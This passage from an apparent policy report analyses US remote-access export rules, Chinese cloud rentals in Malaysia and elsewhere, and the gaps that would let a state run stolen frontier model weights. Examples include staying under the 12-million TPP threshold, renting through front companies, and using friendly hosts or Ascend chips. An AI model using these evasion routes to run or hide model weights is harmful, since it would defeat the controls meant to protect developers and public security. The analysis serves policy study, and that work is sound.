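The hosts' trouble began before the rule was published. By November 13, bankers were telling Teoh that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. YTL's power company, which owns its data center business, lost an eighth of its market value in a few days as investors tried to work out how much it depended on Megaspeed.

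Investors have become choosier since then. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects with mostly Chinese customers, or with no clear way to comply with the US rules, could have trouble raising money. The former project manager, the most pessimistic of Mustaffa's sources, thinks up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He is a single anonymous source, but his estimate is plausible if operators set aside about half of their future capacity for Chinese clients, as he says they may have done. Data centers with established customers and a wider range of services are at less risk. A slowdown may have begun even before November. Malaysia's approvals fell from an average of 48 billion ringgit a quarter in the first half of 2026 to about 28 billion in the third quarter, though approvals vary so much from quarter to quarter that the drop may not mean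 anything.

The Malaysian government has tried to satisfy Washington without driving away Chinese business. On November 18 it said data centers must comply with US AI chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify all 117 approved projects once it had the official requirements, as Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. A week later it advised operators not to host or serve seven companies, including Megaspeed, that the United States had just blacklisted.

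On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but not similar ones on companies from China or elsewhere. He was talking about companies that make chips in Malaysia and where they may export them, although the Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents his remarks as an answer to the new rule. His remarks don't settle whether Malaysia would help to keep Chinese tenants off American chips.

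Malaysia also faces a second risk. President Trump announced in November that he wants to restrict American companies from building data centers overseas. The Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates that this could affect about 10% of the country's planned capacity, Xinhua reports, though the details may not be clear until 2027. Operators could then lose both Chinese and American tenants to separate American policies. If that happens while their existing chips sit idle, some operators will be eager to sign new customers, including small ones with money and unremarkable names.

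## What if the provider is Chinese or the host government is friendly?

Customer screening works only if the provider is willing to turn someone away. A Chinese cloud company has little reason to refuse a Chinese intelligence agency, and perhaps little freedom to. The same problem arises when the host government is helping the thief or would rather not know what its data centers are running.

Using a domestic cloud company abroad is mostly an option for China. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no cloud company with a comparable foreign network, so they would need a foreign one or a friendly host government.

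### Where the Chinese clouds are

Four Chinese companies matter most here. The table shows the main places outside China and Hong Kong where each offered cloud services in 2025, and the documented rentals of advanced chips.

| Company | Foreign cloud regions | Advanced chips documented abroad | Owner of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Southeast Asia, Japan, South Korea, Germany, Britain, the Gulf, the United States, Mexico | Nvidia chips in Malaysia, number unknown | Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary |
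| Tencent | Southeast Asia, Japan, South Korea, Germany, the United States, Brazil | 15,000 B200s in Japan | A Japanese cloud provider |
| ByteDance | Southeast Asia, under the name BytePlus | About 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | Aolani Cloud |
| Huawei | Southeast Asia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Egypt, South Africa, Latin America | No reliable figure | – |

In all three documented cases, a local operator owns the chips and the Chinese company rents them. This is largely because US law has, since November 2023, required exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The retreat from the later Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether this requirement still held. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

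Chinese cloud companies own ordinary servers abroad, usually in rented buildings, and their catalogues have included older Nvidia accelerators such as the 2020 A100. An A100 has at most 80 GB of memory, the same as an H100, so 32 of them could hold a 2 TB model. They would run it slowly, but a small unit might accept that.

### Tenant and creditor

Alibaba's arrangement in Malaysia shows that the legal owner of the chips may matter little. Alibaba rents through a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Apex prepaid Megaspeed and other operators about $4.2 billion for computing in Southeast Asia and took some of their assets as security, according to a Reuters source quoted in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). On Tencent's terms of $80,000 per chip, that would pay for about 52,500 B200s, and a single eight-chip server would be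 0.015% of that total.

Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex in June 2024, according to Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business, which had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.1 billion) at the end of that year. An operator in that position is formally independent, but its compliance staff would find it hard to refuse a server to its main customer, which is also its creditor and has a claim on its machines.

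The Reuters source added that such prepayments are common between data centers and their customers. Nothing about this one suggests a stolen model. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips, and investigators have not found that Megaspeed broke the rules.

Even so, the US government blacklisted Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies on November 23, 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send them American technology, and BIS will normally refuse it. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing does not in itself ban the rental of computing over the internet. The companies can still run the equipment they already have.

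The case also moved slowly. US authorities opened their investigation in 2024 and inspected Megaspeed's Singapore premises with local officials in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company around then. The blacklisting came 17 months later. Someone who needed a stolen model for a single operation could have finished long before that.

### What the National Intelligence Law requires

People who distrust Chinese providers usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. Anyone who obstructs the agencies can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases.

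Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends. The Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued in a 2018 declaration for Huawei, filed with the US telecoms regulator, that the law doesn't reach Huawei's foreign subsidiaries or their staff. It also pointed to the articles that require intelligence agencies to act lawfully and respect companies' legitimate interests. The Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that all subsidiaries of a Chinese group, including those abroad, could be subject to the law because the text has no explicit geographical limit.

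Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, objected to Zhong Lun's approach. He argued that we can learn little from the wording about what a Chinese company could refuse, because no independent court would protect the company if the security services insisted. This seems the strongest of the three positions. A subsidiary in Singapore might have a good legal argument under Singapore law, but its managers report to a headquarters in Hangzhou or Shenzhen whose executives live in China.

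For a stolen model, the argument may not matter much. Intelligence agencies need compulsion to make a company hand over a customer's data or tamper with its products, but to run a model they only need a server, which the company already rents to anybody. A Chinese ministry could open an account through an institute without invoking the law. The law's secrecy duty is probably more useful to the agency than compulsion, since a provider that found out could not lawfully warn the host country or the model's developer.

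The law also has less force over a company like Aolani or Speedmatrix, which owns the machines but isn't part of a Chinese group. US officials suspect that China can influence such companies less formally. They are scrutinizing Megaspeed's former chief executive as a suspected agent of Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy, and Singapore's authorities say they investigated her over possible false declarations about server purchases, not espionage.

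### Ascend chips abroad

Huawei designs its own accelerators, the Ascend series, and can install them abroad without Nvidia's cooperation. The 910C, the leading Ascend chip in 2025, has 128 GB of memory. Sixteen of them would barely hold a 2 TB model, so a working replica would need three eight-chip servers.

The United States has less leverage than usual here because no American company ships the chips. BIS has tried to pressure the buyers instead. In May 2025 it warned that Ascend chips had probably been made with American technology in breach of its rules, so using them could be a violation. Its first announcement said this applied "anywhere in the world", but BIS soon removed those words. A company that does business in dollars or buys other American equipment would still take the warning seriously, but a friendly state running its own data center might not.

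A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips for a national AI project. Those chips would have been enough for 125 copies of the 2 TB model. Her office withdrew the remarks within about a day, and the trade ministry said it was not a government project. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering the older 910B to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, in the low thousands at most.

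Scarcity has probably limited exports of Huawei's Ascend chips more than American law has. Every chip Huawei sends abroad is one that Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance can't have, and those companies are short of them. A thief would also need to adapt the model to Huawei's software, on top of getting an unpublished architecture to run at all. China has little reason to run a stolen model on Ascend chips overseas, because it can use the same chips at home without relying on a foreign host. Ascend exports matter more to a third state that wants to run a stolen model and can't buy from Nvidia.

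### Three kinds of host

A host government can act when a provider won't, because it controls the buildings, electricity and police. How it uses that control depends a good deal on what it has promised the US government.

| Host | Who can inspect | Who can cut supply | Chips already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound by assurances, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia | The host, plus US officials and auditors under the agreed terms | The US, by withdrawing approval or refusing licences | Keep running, but the operator risks losing future shipments |
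| Own permit rules, such as Malaysia | The host; US officials in practice need its cooperation | The US through licences, the host through permits and approvals | Keep running unless the host acts; resale may need a US licence |
| Aligned with the thief | Only the host | The US for lawful shipments, but not for smuggled chips or Ascends | Keep running until they fail |

The Gulf states accepted conditions because they wanted many chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements that it did not publish in detail. At eight chips per copy, either company's full allotment of chips could hold more than 4,000 copies of a 2 TB model.

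The US scheme for validated end users is the best public guide to what such assurances might contain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) vets a data center operator once, and suppliers can then ship to it without a licence for each order. The scheme dates from 2024, and BIS updated it in January 2025 as part of the Diffusion Rule (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025).

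The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published strict hardware conditions with that update. Twice a year, an operator had to report the chips in every facility, including any it had lost, moved or resold. It had to keep records for five years, open them to BIS, and pay for an annual security audit by an approved outside firm. It could not transfer advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company or depend on Chinese advanced chips, which would rule out an Ascend cluster. It also needed a plan to prevent anyone from seizing its chips. An operator from outside a short list of close US allies could join only if its government had an arrangement with Washington, and could lose its status if either side cancelled that arrangement.

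Operators had to report debts and similar obligations to Chinese-headquartered entities, with an exception only for investments of under 1% or $1 million. This condition would have revealed the relationship between Apex and Speedmatrix, because a pledge over a company's servers would have been hard to leave out of the report.

The conditions on use were much looser. They banned support for Chinese military and intelligence bodies and restricted training the most advanced models for foreign customers. But they expressly allowed operators to rent out computing for inference, and would continue to do so unless the United States placed the same limits on domestic data centers. An intelligence agency therefore could not rent in its own name, but a front company running the same stolen model would have looked like a permitted customer. Operators had to keep usage logs, but no condition required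 them to ask where a customer's weights came from.

The conditions cover weights at length, but BIS was worried about theft from the data center. Any connection fast enough to leak a model within six months had to go through a narrow, closely checked interface. For a 2 TB model, that threshold is about 1 megabit per second, slower than most home internet connections. BIS does not seem to have considered a tenant who arrives with weights stolen elsewhere.

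Much of this may now be out of date. The November 2026 rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the legal category for the weights of advanced closed models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Several of the conditions referred to that category, so they no longer have any effect. The same rule restores older licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so the US government can still attach conditions to each licence.

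Assurances are also limited because they bind only a company and its sites, not other providers in the country. Alibaba and Huawei both run cloud regions in Saudi Arabia. Humain could meet every American condition while a Chinese provider there rented older servers to any customer it chose.

### Malaysia's own rules

Malaysia took a different course in July 2025, when its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country, and asked traders to give 30 days' notice. The rule was a response to smuggling and doesn't cover remote use. A tenant in Beijing who logs in to a server in Johor doesn't need a permit under it, because no chip crosses the border.

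The Malaysian ministry says it made routine verification visits to data centers that Speedmatrix occupied, Tan Ai Leng reports. Such visits can confirm that the chips are still there, but they are unlikely to reveal what the chips are running or for whom.

Malaysia advised operators to avoid the seven blacklisted companies but did not order them to. An operator that needs government approval for its next building will probably follow the advice anyway. The records behind such advice aren't always accurate. Several reports counted PT Megaspeed International as Malaysian, and the trade ministry clarified that the company was Indonesian and had no data center business in Malaysia.

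It is unclear what will happen to Speedmatrix's chips. A landlord can evict the company, but it still owns the machines and Apex still has a claim on them. Since November 19, moving advanced chips to a new owner within Malaysia has required a US licence unless the recipient is American-owned and the transfer is reported. Apex would need a licence to seize the servers as security, and BIS would almost certainly refuse it. The chips could sit idle in a warehouse, or someone could keep using them where they are.

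The November rule puts pressure on other operators by threatening their future chip orders. A data center that already provides large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies must get a licence within 90 days, by about February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An owner that switches chips to serving such customers on a large scale after delivery also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The threat gives operators that plan to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips a strong reason to comply, but it matters less to those that have given up on new chips.

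### A host on the thief's side

The third kind of host knows what is running and doesn't mind. Many of the obvious candidates, such as Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea, are under US arms embargoes, so they can't lawfully import advanced chips without a licence. Their data centers would depend on smuggled hardware, older hardware or Huawei Ascend chips. That limits this option to fairly small operations, which are enough for an intelligence unit.

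A country that is friendly to the thief and still on good terms with Washington would be more useful. It could import chips openly for a university or a national AI program and give the thief a few servers. Outside inspectors would find every chip where it should be. If the United States later discovered the arrangement, it could stop further shipments and withhold repairs, but the installed servers might run for years because no export rule gives BIS a way to switch them off.

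### The threat of penalties, and the replies

In the November rule, the US Commerce Department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may penalise the whole country. The rule lists import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system as possible penalties. The companies and people involved could also face blacklisting and temporary export bans. The rule already identifies Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a high risk of diversion.

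Import restrictions are surprising in a chip rule, and they would hurt a heavy exporter like Malaysia far more than losing some Nvidia orders. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which may explain why the rule's threats go beyond BIS's usual tools. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

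The threat best fits large, visible arrangements like ByteDance's, because a government can't easily claim not to know about 36,000 chips. It fits a hidden replica badly. One server is far below the amount of computing at which the rule on remote access applies, so a host that overlooked it would not be tolerating evasion of that rule. A host that filled a hall with Ascends arguably wouldn't be either, since the rule covers remote access to chips under US control and BIS objects to Ascends under other provisions.

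Malaysia has been cooperative in tone but has asked for proof. According to AsiaOne, the trade minister who told operators to comply also said the government had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips and wanted to see the shipping manifests. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. Prime Minister Anwar raised Malaysia's concerns with President Trump at the ASEAN summit in Manila, and with the secretary of state and the trade representative. The Straits Times reports that he sees American companies' investments in Malaysia, including a $15 billion Google project, as his main leverage in the talks.

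Singapore has taken a similar position. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that the country does not want companies to use it to get around US controls. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, and six people linked to the company are under investigation. But in November it complained that the United States had given it only "limited" assistance despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department. Both governments have a point, because although they can search a building and question its managers, the evidence about where the chips came from and who paid for them is scattered across several countries, including the United States.

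China objected the day after BIS released the rule. Its Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If the measures target American companies, host governments can stay out of the dispute. If China instead punishes countries that shut out its cloud companies, a government like Malaysia's would face American penalties for tolerating Chinese tenants and Chinese penalties for evicting them.

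## What do US remote-access rules forbid?

Until November 2026, US export rules let a data center in Malaysia or Japan rent advanced chips to almost any Chinese company. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are for a data center abroad that gives such companies more computing power than about 758 H100s provide. One copy of a stolen model uses roughly 4% of that. The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, and it applies whether or not the customer's model is stolen.

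### Renting as a service

BIS concluded in January 2009, long before anyone rented chips for large AI models, that providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud was not subject to export controls. It said so in an advisory opinion, which is a formal answer to a question about its rules, and confirmed it in 2014.

BIS treated hosted software in much the same way. A foreign customer could use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as the customer couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A data center could therefore lawfully give remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would require a licence, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

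This mattered little until October 2022, when BIS first restricted sales of AI chips to China. Since 2023, BIS has required a licence for shipments to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, but this didn't stop a subsidiary from renting the same chips from a local owner. In guidance from May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explains why that licence requirement later came into doubt. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then declined to enforce.

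US rules limit the freedom to rent out computers. American companies and citizens need a licence to support military-intelligence bodies in China, Russia and several other countries, and renting them a server would presumably count as support. In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers might also need a licence for chips if they knew a cloud provider would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of Chinese companies. That warning was about training, but the licence rule on support would also cover running a finished model if the American provider knew which agency it was serving.

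### Two abandoned rules

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American IaaS providers and their foreign resellers verify the identities and owners of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could be useful for hacking. The department could then have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts from particular people or countries.

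The proposal rested on two executive orders, one on customer identification that President Trump signed in January 2021 and one on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left his own order in place, but the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finished the rule.

The training reports wouldn't have caught a stolen model, because the thief doesn't need to train it. The identity checks would have been more useful against a state that rented in its own name or through a careless front company. But the checks applied to American providers, and the known Chinese rentals are mostly with Asian providers.

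The second abandoned rule was much broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It also controlled the weights of certain advanced models. Biden officials said they had consulted Trump's incoming team on the rule, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS nevertheless announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it.

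### What is left of the control on weights

The control on weights, numbered 4E091 on the Commerce Control List (BIS's catalogue of restricted items), covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A companion provision extended it to models that companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

An export control on weights mainly restrains their owner, because a thief won't apply for a licence. Under 4E091, an American developer might have needed a licence to copy its own model to a server in Brazil. Against a thief, the control would have worked indirectly, by making it risky to handle the stolen copy. BIS's general rules forbid anyone to store, use or service a controlled item if they know that somebody exported it unlawfully. A cloud provider in Johor that discovered a stolen American model on its servers would have had a clear legal problem with the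 United States.

The November 2026 rule abolished the control on model weights before anyone had enforced it. According to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, BIS deleted the list entry, the provision for models trained abroad, the licence requirement and the definition of "model weights".

Unpublished American model weights probably now belong to a catch-all class called EAR99, which covers technology and software with no entry on the US export control list. Sending an EAR99 item to North Korea, a blacklisted company or a Chinese military-intelligence body requires a licence, but sending one to an ordinary Chinese company generally does not. Whether a stolen model in a foreign data center counts as an unlawful export therefore depends on who took it and for whom, which the provider is unlikely to know.

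The theft itself is still a crime. The Economic Espionage Act allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, and laws against hacking also apply. These laws are useful against a bribed employee in California but much less so against an officer in Beijing or Moscow, and they don't require a foreign cloud provider to check anything.

### Remote users of chips in China

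In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed remote access inside China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows H200 exports to be approved case by case, subject to several conditions, which the law firm Pillsbury summarises. A laboratory in the United States, free of Chinese control, must test a sample of the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what its maker ships to customers for use in the United States.

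The relevant condition is that the company receiving the chips must have procedures to screen its customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The application must also list remote users. BIS presumably wanted to stop an approved Chinese company from passing computing power on to the army, or to customers in Russia or Iran.

BIS can refuse further chips to a company that breaks these conditions. Detecting a breach is harder, because American inspectors can't visit a Chinese data center without the Chinese government's cooperation. Chinese companies must also do the screening themselves, and they would find it hard to turn away their own government. The condition could be an obstacle for a Russian or Iranian agency hoping to run a stolen model in China, provided China wanted to enforce it.

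### The November 2026 rule

Ten months later, in another rule, BIS applied the same concern to data centers outside China. Following an executive order, BIS now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence".

BIS still doesn't regulate the rental itself. The new section of the regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, applies to whoever exports the chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. That company needs a licence when these conditions are all met:

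- The goods are advanced accelerators, servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
- They are for a data center that will give computing power, directly or indirectly, to an entity with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in Macau or a country in Group D:5, which is BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo.
- The computing power exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of chip power.
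- The company has "knowledge" of all this at the time.

The rule applies wherever the data center is, as long as the chips move abroad. The new section is aimed at a data center in, say, Japan with customers from the embargoed countries, of which Johnson (2026) counts more than 20. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson wrongly describes the rule as restricting sales to data centers in the embargoed countries, but those sales already needed a licence.

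In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer that awareness when a company has deliberately avoided finding out. BIS also expects exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so an exporter that asks no questions is taking a serious risk. It would be in a much better position if it had asked sensible questions, even if the customer had lied convincingly.

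The test also covers computing provided "to or for" a D:5 company, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese. A front company renting for a Beijing ministry should count too, if it rents enough computing. But in practice the exporter has to know about the ministry, which the front company is set up to hide. A thief from a country outside Group D:5 can rent any amount.

#### Chips that are already installed

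The November rule depends on BIS's older definition of a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end user or end use. Suppose a data center in Johor buys chips to serve Malaysian banks and two years later assigns most of them to ByteDance. The data center needs a licence for that change in use, even though the chips haven't moved.

A foreign-made product can usually be exempt from US export rules if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster points out that this exemption does not apply to the new control, so a server maker in Taiwan can't use it for an Nvidia chip.

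BIS is in a weaker legal position over data centers that were already serving D:5 companies before the rule. If such a data center misses the 90-day deadline in February, BIS threatens only its future chip supply and doesn't order it to stop serving those companies, probably because it isn't exporting or transferring anything new. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". They are hard to reconcile with the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which many operators relied on. But suing over them would be difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review.

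#### Exceptions

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exception will help companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on them. It also gives some legal importance to what a customer renting the chips says it uses them for.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it could approve a large Chinese tenant if it found the conditions acceptable.

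#### The five-country requirement

Another requirement in the same rule may affect small providers more. Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, with no 12-million-unit threshold. American-owned recipients are exempt if the sender reports the shipments, and Gayed says the first monthly reports were due on December 1, 2026.

This lets BIS set conditions on remote use even for a provider with a single server room, at least when the provider buys new chips. The American exception doesn't apply to the remote-access control, so an American cloud company with a large Chinese tenant in Malaysia faces the same restriction as a Malaysian company.

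### How BIS counts to 12 million

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second at its peak, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives practically the same TPP. The threshold of 12,000,000 is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s.

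BIS adds up the chips in a single data center, or in several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls that a provider runs as one cloud region would presumably count together, but two unrelated companies' data centers presumably would not, even if they had the same tenant. This way of counting restricts inference less than training, because inference is easier to split among sites.

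It is less clear whether the 12 million threshold applies to each D:5 customer separately or to all of them together. BIS refers to computing for "companies" in its summary but for "an entity" in its longer explanation. Morrison Foerster uses the plural and Wiley uses the singular. Both firms call the threshold "aggregate", but that doesn't help much, because it might only mean that BIS adds up the chips.

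It seems more likely that the limit is meant to be shared, because otherwise a data center could rent all its capacity to Chinese tenants without a licence, as long as no single tenant exceeded the limit. Morrison Foerster also advises operators to consider separating D:5 customers' computing from everyone else's, which makes most sense if the limit is shared. But the question is open, and the firm lists the threshold and how to add up computing among the main issues for companies to raise before the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

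Whether tenants share the limit or each have their own matters for small tenants. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 B200s in the same building, each uses 3.6 million TPP and together they use 36 million. If they share the limit, the data center is at three times the threshold and needs a licence, and BIS can ask about all ten, including one that is running a stolen model. If each has its own limit, the rule doesn't apply to any of them.

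TPP is also an odd unit for the threshold because it measures how fast chips can work, not how much computing they do. Under a literal reading of the rule, a company that rents 1,000 B200s for a day is far above the threshold, while one that rents 300 for a year is below it, even though the second gets about 110 times as much computing.

### How much inference fits under the threshold

The table applies the threshold to a model that takes up 2 TB and runs on whole servers of eight chips each. The last column shows how many copies of the model a data center could run without exceeding 12 million TPP.

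| Accelerator | Trillions of operations per second × bits | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Chips per copy | Copies below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 | 32 | 23 |
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 | 16 | 47 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 333 | 16 | 20 |
| B300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 200 | 8 | 25 |

Some versions of the B300 are about a tenth slower, so a few more of them would fit.

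The H200 does best because it has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but much more memory. BIS devised TPP to compare chips' computing speed, and it doesn't count memory. Memory limits how many copies of a large model a cluster can hold, so TPP is a poor guide to that number.

The known Chinese rentals are far over the limit. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are as powerful as B200s, they total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. Tencent's contract is 45 times the limit and ByteDance's is 108 times. The 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 would have been 2.7 times the limit, so the rule covers even a training run that uses relatively little computing power.

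The small intelligence unit's single server of eight B300s uses 480,000 TPP, or 4% of the limit. Five such servers, enough for thirty hacking agents, use 20%. A thousand agents on separate servers would need nearly six times the limit, but better equipment would let more agents run within it. Two of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets come to 8.6 million TPP. If their lower cost per token reflects four times the output per chip, they could run about 500 agents without a licence.

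Answering ordinary questions takes less computing than running agents. The threshold equals about 42% of the average fleet in DeepSeek's 2025 disclosure, and that share would have generated around 70 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek's service. A model like Kimi K3, which needs 2.8 times as much computing per token, might generate 25 billion, enough for half a million analysts using 50,000 tokens a day each. The real number would be lower, because the estimate assumes engineering as good as DeepSeek's and demand spread evenly over the day. Even so, a government could give a whole ministry access to a stolen model and stay under the threshold.

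BIS says it wants to prevent the use of computing on a scale suited to "training or running" advanced models. The threshold is much better suited to preventing training than running, since one server is enough to run such a model. The number may be based on the Diffusion Rule, which let exporters send a buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) describes this amount as posing no significant risk to national security. That exception was for buyers from outside the embargoed countries, so a limit of less than half as much for D:5 companies looks fairly strict.

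To cover a single server, a threshold would have to be as low as about 400,000 TPP. Every Chinese start-up that rents a server would then come under the licensing system, along with its provider. BIS would have to review thousands of harmless applications, and a front company with a clean registration still wouldn't apply for a license.

### Data centers on American soil

The November rule applies only to exports and movements abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent any number of chips located in the United States unless financial sanctions or the ban on helping military intelligence applies. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without overturning it.

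This gap probably matters less for a stolen model than for ordinary Chinese AI companies. The FBI can get a warrant for a server in the United States, and the model's developer can sue in an American court. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have to be confident or desperate to run it there. But a large American cloud has many customers, so a front company might reasonably expect to go unnoticed.

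### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 Act that lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. The bill would add remote access to that list, so BIS could require a licence to use a controlled chip over a network, as it does to ship one.

The bill would give BIS two powers it lacks now. BIS could regulate access to data centers in the United States, because chips on American soil are under American jurisdiction. It could also forbid the service itself without waiting for a sale or a change of use, even at a data center that never planned to buy another chip.

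The bill would ban nothing until BIS wrote rules on which chips, customers and amounts to cover, and BIS could keep the present threshold. The bill would not make a small hidden replica easier to find, but it would give BIS a firmer basis for demanding that providers identify their customers at any scale, which the 2024 proposal would have required of American companies.

Supporters of a remote-access statute, including the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argue that it makes little sense to forbid the sale of a B200 to a company in Beijing but let the same company use 15,000 of them in Japan. A statute would also relieve BIS of having to stretch the meaning of "transfer" to cover a machine that hasn't moved.

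The opponents' best argument is that renting gives the United States more control than selling. A provider can close an account at once, whereas a chip in Shenzhen will work for years. Renting also creates records outside China that investigators may be able to read. Chinese companies that can't rent American chips will also spend more of their money on Huawei's. They will have less computing power in the short run, but over ten years their spending might help Huawei make a much better product.

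Current policy follows neither side. The US government has opened the way for H200 sales to China that could exceed 400,000 chips, more than 500 times the rental threshold. BIS reviews applications for both sales and rentals case by case, so it could in principle treat them consistently. For now, a Chinese company might find it easier to own H200s in China, where American officials can hardly inspect them, than to rent a thousand in Malaysia.

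Others worry about how broadly the government might use a power over remote access. Gayed, who writes for investors and dislikes export controls generally, says the Diffusion Rule drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. He welcomes the November rule because it applies to fewer customers. A general power over remote access could push allies toward those suppliers again if a later administration used it broadly. Foreign companies with no connection to China might hesitate to depend on American clouds if a new rule could lock them out. How serious this risk is depends on the rules BIS would write, which nobody has seen.

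The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, which suggests that few members found the objections persuasive. Neither that bill nor the Cloud Security Act, a separate bill on rented computing, had become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

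## Can a provider find out who the customer is?

A provider can usually find out which company signed the contract and whose bank account pays the bill. It is much harder to find out who really controls that company, and if the customer lets someone else use the machines, the provider may never learn who that person or group is. A state that sets up its front company carefully would probably pass the checks that most providers make today.

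### Six checks

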